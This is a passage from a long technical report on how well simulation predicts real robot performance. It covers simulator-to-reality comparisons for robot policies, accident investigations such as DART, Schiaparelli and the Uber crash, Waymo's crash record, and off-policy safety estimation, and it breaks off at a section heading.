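| End-to-end, version 3 | 61% | 10% | Not run |
| End-to-end, version 4 | 48% | 30% | 23% |

The success rate of version 4 of the end-to-end learning system, which ran in all six homes, fell from 48 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in reality. The paper's headline drop, from 77 to 23 per cent, compares that real result with the simulation result of version 1, which failed all ten of its real runs.

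Among the end-to-end versions, those that scored better in simulation scored worse in reality. With only ten runs each, the exact order is uncertain, since a difference of three successes to none could easily be luck. Still, choosing the version with the best simulated score would have meant deploying one that found nothing in its ten real runs.

Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference between the designs mainly to images. A map of a home looks much the same in simulation as in reality, but a simulated photograph does not look like a real one. The average precision of an object detector trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10 when they ran it on real ones.

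The modular policy's averages were fairly close in simulation and reality, but it failed for different reasons. Five of its six real failures came from depth sensor errors, for instance when a mirror caused false readings, whereas the simulator used perfect depth data. More than half of the simulated failures came from misidentified objects, often because the 3D scans were poor, but misidentification caused no real failures. An engineer who used the simulated failures to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition instead of depth sensing.

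Gervet and colleagues also report a correlation between the outcomes of individual runs, which was 0.70 for the modular policy in the home they had copied into the simulator. This figure is hard to interpret because they give a value of 0.20 for version 1, which failed every real run, and a Pearson correlation is undefined in that case. Most of their values match the share of runs that had the same outcome in simulation and in reality. If they calculated that share, the modular policy failed two of its ten runs in simulation and a different run in the real home.

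### Correct ranking, correct average, correct worst case

Suppose an engineer tests two walking policies on four floors, in simulation and on the robot. The table gives their success rates.

| Floor | Policy A, simulated | Policy A, real | Policy B, simulated | Policy B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 94% | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Tile | 92% | 98% | 84% | 86% |
| Gravel | 90% | 98% | 82% | 82% |
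| Wet tile | 88% | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Average | 91% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Worst | 88% | 68% | 80% | 74% |

The simulator correctly ranks A above B on average and predicts both averages exactly, but it puts A's worst case at 88 per cent when the real figure is 68. A guarantee that A succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time on every floor would hold in simulation and fail on real wet tile. An engineer who cares most about the worst floor would also choose the wrong policy by relying on the simulator, because B does better on that floor in reality.

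The averages match exactly because the simulator slightly underestimates performance on three floors and greatly overestimates it on the fourth. Comparing only the averages would miss these errors.

A high correlation is a weaker result than matching averages. For example, simulated success rates of 90, 80 and 70 per cent have a correlation of 1 with real rates of 45, 40 and 35 per cent. Researchers therefore often also report other measures. One is the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains. It counts only ranking mistakes, weighted by the gap between the policies' real scores. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If a simulator reverses two policies whose real success rates differ by 10 points and ranks a third correctly,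 the result is 0.067.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, also uses the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates. This measures whether a simulator is too optimistic overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so it is zero in the example with four floors.

### Recent comparisons for robot arms

Most of the recent paired comparisons test robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several report close agreement. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores for picking up objects and the results of 752 real trials from RoboArena, a project that spreads robot tests across institutions. Its correlations for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, were also positive but less certain. *WorldComposer*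 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks. Its simulated and real success rates were also nearly equal, which a correlation alone would not show.

The strength of such evidence varies a lot. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator's ranking of three policies with real results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but drew the starting positions from the data used to train its simulator, so the test shows how well the simulator predicts familiar situations. Even in those situations, simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones.

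That study also included partly trained policies, which is useful for checking whether simulated results track progress during training. However, adding weak policies that fail both in simulation and in reality tends to raise the correlation, even if the simulated results don't distinguish between the good ones. A correlation therefore depends on the policies compared as well as on the simulator.

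*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on the same five policies and nine tasks, using 1,115 real runs. The researchers changed the scene in four ways and measured how well each simulator ranked the policies. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of scores.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
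|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed and no better than chance when the appearance changed. These figures are rough because a random ranking of five policies scores 0.7 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had only 45 real runs for each kind of change, five on each of nine tasks, which measure a success rate near 50 per cent to within about 15 points either way.

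On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, followed by changes in layout. REALM showed the same pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance by far the most. SIMPLER did not include unfamiliar objects, so an engineer could not have used it to find the worst of the four conditions.

REALM's average rank correlation rose to 0.875 after the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a small amount of its data, probably because unfamiliar images alone can make a policy do badly in a simulator. Too much fine-tuning can undo the benefit by teaching the policy fixed movements. *PolaRiS* (2025), which reports strong correlations in unfamiliar scenes, also fine-tunes every policy briefly before testing it in simulation.

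### Accurate success rates and missed violations

All of these studies compare how often policies succeed, and *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares how often they break safety rules. (Yiyan Peng, the first author, is not the Peng of the puck-pushing experiment.) In one scene, a robot arm had to take an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the other, it had to open a drawer without knocking anything over. Each of three policies ran 30 times in the original scenes and 30 times in changed scenes, where either the target object looked different or the objects were in different places.

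The table combines the three policies, so each percentage comes from 90 runs.

| Scene | Success, simulated | Success, real | Rule broken, simulated | Rule broken, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 63% | 56% | 0% | 4% |
| Tableware, changed | 46% | 54% | 0% | 59% |
| Drawer, original | 26% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Drawer, changed | 11% | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| All | 36% | 37% | 13% | 34% |

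The simulator predicted the overall success rate to within one percentage point. It also correctly ranked the three policies in all four settings by how often they succeeded without breaking a rule. Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for broken rules.

With the changed tableware, 90 simulated runs without a violation would normally give 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 3.3 per cent, but the rate in real runs was 59 per cent. More simulated runs would not have helped, since four fine-tuned policies in the full benchmark completed 3,300 simulated runs on tableware tasks without breaking a rule.

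Some of the difference may come from the method, because the real scenes only approximated the simulated ones, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated runs. But a stricter human judge is unlikely to explain all of it, because the real violation rate in the original tableware scene was only 4 per cent. Peng and colleagues conclude that the kinds of unsafe behaviour carry over to the real robot but their frequency does not.

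Even the success rates were less accurate than the totals suggest. For a single policy in a single setting, the simulated rate was off by an average of 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Similarly, in the drawer results for the original scene, the overall violation rates nearly match, but one policy broke a rule in 12 simulated runs and 21 real ones, while the other two broke fewer rules in reality than in simulation.

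### Ranking walking policies by a nearby worst case

Simulated averages may mislead, so an engineer might instead rank policies by their worst-case performance under conditions slightly different from the simulated ones. Khor and Weng (2025) tried this on a Unitree G1 humanoid in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*. Training saves many versions of a policy, and once the reward levels off, simulated scores are a poor guide to which version will walk best.

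Their method first records how often each state occurs when a policy runs in simulation. Call this distribution q. It then looks for another distribution ρ over the same states that makes the average reward as low as possible, subject to

Σ ρ(s)² / q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The left side is zero when ρ equals q and grows as they become more different, so k limits how far the method can depart from the simulation. The engineer ranks the policies by their lowest average reward within this limit.

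Khor and Weng compared 13 policies for stepping in place on a flat floor. The rankings from an ordinary simulator and from one with an adversary both had a Spearman correlation below 0.25 with the real ranking. The new method reached 0.55 at the best value of k. They also ran five policies over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. With a reward for stability, the correlation was −0.3 for the ordinary simulated score and reached 0.9 with the new method. With a broader reward, the ordinary score already ranked all five policies correctly.

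These results are promising but weak. Khor and Weng varied k and compared the outcomes with the real ranking, so the highest figures depend on selecting k with the real ranking already known. Even without a choice of k, a random ranking of five policies scores 0.9 or higher about 4 per cent of the time. All the policies came from only two training runs. Khor and Weng kept testing until each average reward reached a chosen precision, but they do not say how many physical runs this took. If many of the measurements came from successive moments of the same run, they were not independent, and the real ranking is less certain than it appears.

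Khor and Weng also claim to prove that their ranking is at least as likely to be correct as the simulator's, for every k and any size of sim-to-real gap. The proof fails at its first step, which is that moving probability towards bad outcomes reduces the variance of the reward. If a policy earns 1 in 90 per cent of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.09. If the bad states become three times as common, the variance rises to 0.21.

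The next step is to infer that one error is smaller than another because its upper limit is lower. This does not follow, because an error can be far below its limit. The last step shows at most that the estimated difference between two policies varies less, which helps only if the average estimate has the correct sign.

A simple case contradicts the theorem. One policy earns 1 in 90 per cent of states and 0 in the rest, while a second earns 0.8 in every state. The simulator is perfect, so the real averages are also 0.9 and 0.8, and the simulator ranks the policies correctly. With k at 2.5, the value that worked best on the flat floor, the first policy's worst case is about 0.43. The second policy's is 0.8, because it never earned less in simulation. The method therefore wrongly ranks the second policy above the first.

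The second policy's score also shows why the method gives no guarantee for a real robot. The method changes how often simulated states occur but cannot add new ones. If the real robot slips on a surface that the simulator lacks, the calculated worst case leaves out the slip, whatever the value of k. Khor and Weng's experiments test only whether the method ranks policies correctly, not whether real rewards stay above the calculated worst case.

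### What the published record leaves out

If researchers publish successes more often than failures, the published record will overstate how often transfer succeeds, even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose 100 teams move a policy to a robot and 30 succeed. If 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures are published, readers see 27 successes and 14 failures, a success rate of 66 per cent instead of 30. Nobody knows the true publication rates, so nobody can correct for them. The certified controllers in the previous section's table also come from published work, and other teams may have had failures that they never wrote up. He and Xu call for researchers to record failed transfers alongside successful ones.

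Selection also happens within a single project. According to Khor and Weng, engineers commonly take several policies with high simulated rewards, try them on the robot, and keep one that works. Khor and Weng know of no publication that addresses this step explicitly. If one policy in ten works and the paper describes only that one, readers see a successful transfer, but an engineer who trains one policy with the published method will probably get one that fails on the robot.

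Choosing a policy from real trials is reasonable and may be the safest way to choose one. But the chosen policy's success rate in those trials is biased upward, much as simulation optimization bias inflates results in simulation, so the engineer needs new trials on the robot to estimate the true rate.

Gervet and colleagues report all four end-to-end versions and explain that they used real runs to pick the one for the larger test. This is good disclosure because readers shown only version 4 would not have known that the version with the best simulated score never succeeded in the real home.

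Real data can also influence results through the simulator. Even before a zero-shot transfer, engineers may have measured the motors, adjusted the friction or changed the randomization ranges after earlier policies failed. Kadian and colleagues disclosed that the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18 before they used real results to adjust the simulator and 0.844 afterwards. If they had reported only the second figure, readers could have mistaken it for a prediction.

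He and Xu recommend that papers list the demonstrations, robot trials, computing and human help used on the target robot separately from the resources used in the original training. Real trials can test a guaranteed limit if an engineer sets it beforehand. If the engineer instead adjusts the simulator until its limit agrees with the trials, those trials can no longer test it.

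## Accident investigations that found the assumed conditions too narrow

Researchers can leave a failed transfer out of a paper, but a crashed airliner or Mars lander usually leads to an investigation, which can show which assumptions were wrong. In the six cases below, engineers had relied on simulation, a safety assessment or test drives, and none of the published accounts mentions a mathematical proof of a worst-case limit. In several cases, information available before the accident could have exposed the mistake. But these cases are known because something failed, so they can't show how often narrow assumptions cause accidents. Waymo's driverless cars offer better evidence of that, because the company also counts the miles they drive without crashing.

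### A receiver with no velocity error

NASA launched the DART spacecraft on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. About 11 hours into the planned 24-hour mission, DART detected that it was out of fuel and began to withdraw. It had already hit the satellite almost four minutes earlier. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART met none of its 14 requirements for close manoeuvring.

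DART's software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed, and compared it with measurements from a GPS receiver. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's readings. But the receiver's velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which shifts the estimated position by 108 metres if left uncorrected for three minutes. Each restart therefore introduced a new error, and the estimate drifted from the measurements until the software restarted again about three minutes later. This continued throughout the mission, and the thrusters wasted fuel responding to the incorrect data.

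The preflight simulations could not reveal this problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team thought the navigation software didn't use the receiver's velocity measurements, so nobody saw a reason to correct the error or add it to the simulator.

The software was required to handle velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second in either direction, but the design failed with a real receiver whose error was less than a third of that. The simulations had covered only one point in the uncertainty set, an error of zero.

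A late change to a setting called the gain made the problem worse. The gain determines how far the software moves its estimate towards each new measurement. Engineers corrected a units error in one of the simulation models, then lowered the gain because this improved performance in simulation. With the launch approaching, they didn't test the change adequately. The lower gain made the software rely too heavily on its own estimate, so the calculations could never converge after the first restart. The investigators later used preflight test data to show that the original gain would have ended the cycle of restarts.

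DART also collided with the satellite because it never began measuring the distance between them with a more accurate sensor. To do so, it had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, which it missed by less than 2 metres. DART's collision-avoidance system used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was retreating.

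The team's failure analysis had considered a navigation component stopping completely, but not one that kept working badly. NASA summarizes two recommendations that address this: engineers should check simulation models as rigorously as flight software, and collision avoidance should have sensors independent of the main navigation system.

### A parachute that pulled unevenly

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) lander intended to test a method of landing on Mars. Before the flight, engineers set the design margins using Monte Carlo simulations, which draw uncertain parameters at random for each run. The official inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), describes this approach as state of the art and warns that a mistake in any one of the simulator's component models can ruin the result.

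On 19 October 2016, the lander's parachute opened at an estimated 2.05 times the speed of sound, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. But the lander then swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. A parachute opening at that speed repeatedly expands and contracts, so its pull on the lander varies. The simulator didn't include this effect, and the inquiry found that it could explain the high rotation rates by itself.

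The swing led to the loss of the lander because of how the software handled the sensor's limit. When the sensor reached its maximum, it raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered.

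At 150 degrees per second, for example, this assumption would add about 2 degrees of error in 15 milliseconds, but 150 degrees in a full second. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

The software then used this angle to work out the altitude:

altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so at that tilt a measured distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. The software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off, as if the lander had already reached the ground. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

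Before the crash, the simulations had produced a case with rotation above 150 degrees per second, but engineers didn't investigate the worst combinations of conditions around it and allowed too small a margin. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed parachute model, and a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier NASA flights had also shown that such violent motion was to be expected.

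The project had cancelled a physical test, a parachute drop from high altitude, but the inquiry concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem. The drop would have taken place below the speed of sound, and the motion becomes severe at about twice that speed.

Tolker-Nielsen calls the flag's duration the fundamental cause. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and engineers would probably never have found the other faults. They might have taken the successful landing as evidence that their parachute model was adequate.

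### A crater rim on the new route

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023. According to the company's analysis of the crash (ispace, 2023), the lander completed its planned deceleration and was descending upright at less than 1 metre per second. Its software calculated that it had reached the surface, but it was still about 5 kilometres up and would have needed more than 80 minutes to land at that speed. It ran out of fuel and probably fell the rest of the way.

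The error began when the lander flew over the rim of a crater and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altitude measured by its laser rangefinder rose sharply. The software treated the large difference between this measurement and its own estimate as a sensor fault, and stopped using the rangefinder's readings. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the rangefinder had been correct.

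ispace had added this filter to make the lander more robust. A broken altitude sensor can produce sudden jumps, and rejecting them keeps the lander stable. But the filter depended on the assumption that the terrain would never produce a jump that large. The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and the new route crossed the crater rim. It had run numerous landing simulations, but these did not adequately include the terrain on that route.

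Simulation could have covered this condition, but it was left out. A terrain model with a steep rim would have tested it, which more runs over smoother ground could not do.

The software on all three spacecraft detected disagreement between two sources of navigation data but handled it badly. DART discarded its estimate and restarted with data from a receiver whose velocity reading was biased. Schiaparelli combined a correct radar distance with a badly wrong estimate of its tilt. The ispace lander kept a wrong altitude estimate and rejected a correct measurement. The designers had decided which source to trust without adequately testing what would happen if that source was wrong.

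The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended basic checks that do not require a better model of the parachute or the terrain, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop of several kilometres in one second. These checks could have caught the error whatever its cause, although the lander would still have needed another way to navigate. The inquiry thought one was available, since the radar could have helped to estimate the lander's tilt.

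### A control fault without its alarms

Part of the wrong assumption about the Boeing 737 MAX concerned people. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It could activate when either of the aircraft's two sensors showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high.

Boeing's engineers tested what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake by moving the stabilizer in a flight simulator at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would. The simulated aircraft's nose tipped down, the trim wheel turned and the controls became heavier. Boeing assumed, as guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed, that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately. It classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

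*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in 2019, found that the simulator tests of MCAS had reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false sensor reading that activates MCAS can also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the simulator received none of these warnings.

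On 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. Over six minutes, the aircraft automatically trimmed its nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the other, and all 157 people on board died.

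The Lion Air aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, who eventually switched off the electric control of the stabilizer and landed. The three crews responded differently to similar faults, and the NTSB found that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The safety assessment had, in effect, considered only an immediate and correct reaction by the pilots.

The mistake also mattered for hazard classification, which determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. If pilots respond more slowly than the tests suggest, a hazard may deserve a higher classification, and the aircraft may need more protection. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

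The NTSB based these findings on preliminary information, before either crash investigation was complete. Even so, the findings show a clear gap between the test and the real fault. A simulator can reproduce an aircraft's motion accurately and still omit something that affects how the pilot responds.

### Crossing where there was no crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

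The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The table lists the main classification changes the NTSB found in the vehicle's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
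| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the test vehicle's path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict until 1.2 seconds before impact that she would move into the vehicle's path.

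The vehicle had enough room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the vehicle could still have stopped in about 42 metres. The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time and the brakes were strong enough, so the prediction was the weak point.

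By the time the software recognized the danger, it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking after false alarms. By the end of that second a collision was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to use emergency braking in that case. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The software could have predicted that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The assumption about where people cross therefore did the most harm when combined with the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after such a change.

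Uber's design, like that of the 737 MAX, depended on a person responding quickly to a fault. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all its test locations, none of which involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian. If the 50,000 trips had been independent and all used the same software, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle hit a pedestrian on fewer than about one trip in 17,000. The record was therefore compatible with a rate far too high for a large fleet. It also gave little information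 about what would happen when someone crossed the road at night, because it combined those trips with all the others.

The NTSB report includes simulations that Volvo ran to find out whether the car's original emergency braking would have helped. Uber had disabled that system while its own software was driving. In 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash, the car avoided the pedestrian, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, as DART's simulated receiver did, and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results suggest that the disabled system would have reduced the danger, but they don't guarantee it.

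### Widening the range after a failure

India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed on the Moon in September 2019. According to *Report on the Loss of Vikram Lander* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), the Indian space agency, ISRO, had not revealed the cause by 2021. The explanation therefore comes from later statements by the agency's former chairmen, not from a published inquiry report.

K. Sivan, who led ISRO at the time of the launch, told Science Chronicle (2025) that the engines produced more than half thrust when commanded to produce exactly half. The variation was larger than the preflight simulations had assumed. The guidance system could not handle the deviation, malfunctioned, and commanded full thrust. This is the clearest case of too narrow a range, because the simulations already included variation in thrust.

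A wider thrust range might not have been enough to save the lander. S. Somanath, who later led ISRO, described several problems that combined during the descent. NYU's *When all the windows align* reports that they included software limits on how fast the lander could rotate and motors that responded too slowly to commands. Either problem would make it harder for a lander to correct its course after receiving too much thrust.

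For Chandrayaan-3, the agency replaced what Somanath called a success-based design with a failure-based one. He told Rediff (2023) that engineers had considered failures of sensors, engines, algorithms and calculations, and had programmed the lander to cope with them. The engineers widened the assumed conditions to include new kinds of failure as well as larger deviations.

Chandrayaan-3 landed successfully in August 2023, after Chandrayaan-2 crashed in 2019. This is encouraging, but it isn't clear how much the wider set of assumed conditions contributed, because the engineers changed many other things at the same time. One landing is also weak evidence of reliability, since a lander that fails half the time could easily succeed once.

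### What kind of assumption was wrong

The table groups the failures by the assumption that did not hold. The last column gives the evidence engineers had relied on, according to the published accounts.

| System | What engineers assumed | What was different | Kind of error | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | The receiver measures velocity perfectly | A bias of about 0.6 m/s | Sensor error missing from the simulator, though within the required range | Simulation and some hardware tests |
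| Schiaparelli | A simpler parachute motion and a 15 ms warning flag | A varying pull and a much longer flag | Unmodelled mechanism, plus a wrong fixed value | Monte Carlo simulation |
| ispace lander | No terrain step large enough to resemble a sensor fault | A 3 km step at a crater rim | Condition left out | Numerous landing simulations |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots respond immediately to a stabilizer fault | Several other alerts at the same time | Condition left out | Safety assessment with simulator tests, approved by the FAA |
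| Uber test vehicle | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | A pedestrian crossing elsewhere | Condition left out | Test drives on public roads |
| Chandrayaan-2 | Thrust varies within a certain range | A larger variation | Range too narrow | Simulation |

Chandrayaan-2 is the only one of the six cases in which the main problem was a range that was too narrow. Widening the ranges of parameters already in the simulations would not have added the velocity error in DART's receiver or the crater rim on the ispace lander's route. The six cases were selected for their variety, so they cannot show which kind of error is most common.

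If DART's engineers had tried to prove mathematically that the navigation software worked for every velocity error up to 2 metres per second, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. But a proof that assumed a perfect receiver, as the simulator did, could have succeeded without exposing it. A proof based on Schiaparelli's parachute model would also have left out the motion that saturated the sensor, much as the proofs for the small racing car left out reflective walls.

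The 737 MAX had the most formal safety case of the six, in that regulations set out what Boeing had to demonstrate and the FAA approved the result. But the hazard assessment relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond, which had not been tested in a simulator under realistic conditions. The FAA's approval did not prove the assessment correct, and even a proof of the software's behaviour would not have shown whether that assumption held.

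### Accidents have no denominator

These accidents alone do not show how often systems with wrong assumptions fail. Suppose 1,000 systems go into service with at least one wrong assumption each, and 10 of them crash. Investigators would find a wrong assumption in all 10 crashes, although only 1 per cent of the systems had failed. To calculate that percentage, someone would also have to examine the 990 that did not crash.

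Investigators look most closely at the departures from expected conditions that preceded a disaster, but some departures do no serious harm. Schiaparelli's spin rate behaved unexpectedly during its descent, but the inquiry found no link between this and the crash. A similar anomaly had occurred in NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, whose rover Opportunity landed successfully.

Hindsight can also make a missing condition look more obvious than it was. The 10-year crash history of the road in Tempe listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries near the crash site. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians there in a day, but a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. An engineer looking only at the crash history could have concluded that pedestrians were not a serious risk there, even though that history recorded collisions with human drivers and did not show how Uber's software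 would treat a person in the road.

### Waymo's predictions and its service record

The record of Waymo's driverless taxis includes successful trips as well as crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the company (2021) reconstructed, in simulation, 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one vehicle in each crash with a simulated car running Waymo's software.

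In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced a vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82 per cent) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome did not change.

Four years later, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reported the fleet's actual crash rates in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The figures cover driving without a human behind the wheel up to January 2025. The fleet had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

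The large reductions are consistent with the simulated results and are much stronger evidence of safety than simulation alone. Waymo's vehicles drove about 100 times as far as Uber's would have in 50,000 trips around their 11-mile Tempe route. The comparison with human drivers also provides a benchmark for the crash count, although Waymo researchers carried out both studies.

However, the service record does not directly test the predictions. The simulations estimated the share of past fatal crashes that the software would have avoided, while the service figures compare rates of all crashes above a certain severity. The fleet had also expanded from the Phoenix area to other cities, and the software had changed.

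Fatal crashes are too rare for 56.7 million miles to settle the original question. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have roughly an even chance of driving that far without a death.

The set of reconstructed crashes was also incomplete because it came from human driving and could not include kinds of crashes that only driverless cars cause. A service record includes such crashes even if nobody predicted them, which is one of its main advantages over simulation.

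Cars with a low average crash rate can still have a specific fault. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In December 2025, it recalled software again because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Neither problem contradicts the low crash rates, because cars rarely encounter a chain across the road or a stopped school bus. But a single collision with a chain would have disproved a guarantee that the cars never hit a stationary barrier.

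## Deployment guarantees computed from real-world data

An engineer who doubts that an uncertainty set contains the real system can widen the set, or use data from the real system to test the policy or the assumptions behind it. The Dejavu method uses recordings of a trusted policy to decide whether a new policy is safe enough to replace it, and an inaccurate simulator does not weaken its guarantee. But Dejavu needs a safe policy to start with, and its developers have tested it only in simulation. Runtime monitors check a model's assumptions while the machine is running. One monitor kept a real quadrotor from hitting the ground, but monitors can miss errors or raise the alarm too late.

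### Judging a new policy from an old policy's runs

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) start with a baseline policy that already runs safely on the real system. They train a candidate policy in simulation and want to know its average cost on the real system before it runs there. The cost of a run could be the number of steps spent above a speed limit, with later steps counting for less. The candidate is safe if its average cost does not exceed a chosen threshold.

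Dejavu estimates this average from runs of the baseline policy. It gives more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often, and less weight to actions that it would take less often:

importance weight = candidate's probability of the action / baseline's probability of the action

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corner tightly or widely, and an engineer records 1,000 turns under the baseline policy.

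| Turn | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Recorded turns | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 20% | 40% | 2 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Wide | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 800 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | | | | 1,000 | 28 | 46 |

The baseline policy collided in 2.8 per cent of turns, and the estimate for the candidate is 4.6 per cent. If the limit is 4 per cent, the engineer should not deploy the candidate. A simulator's prediction that tight turns are harmless would not change this estimate.

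For a run of many steps, Dejavu multiplies the weights of the individual steps. The probability of a whole run depends on the policy's choices and on how the real system responds. The probability of each response to a given action is the same whichever policy chose the action, so the response probabilities cancel when one policy's run probability is divided by the other's. The engineer therefore doesn't need to model joint friction or play in the gears, because the recorded runs already include their effects.

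The product of the weights can become very large. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of ten actions, the run's weight is 1,024, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess cap the product, at about 2.7 in their experiments. They also penalize the candidate during training for differing from the baseline, so the method suits a series of small changes. If the baseline never turns tightly, its runs contain no information about tight turns. A baseline that always responds to a situation the same way therefore cannot be used to evaluate a candidate that responds differently.

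### A bound that holds at every sample size

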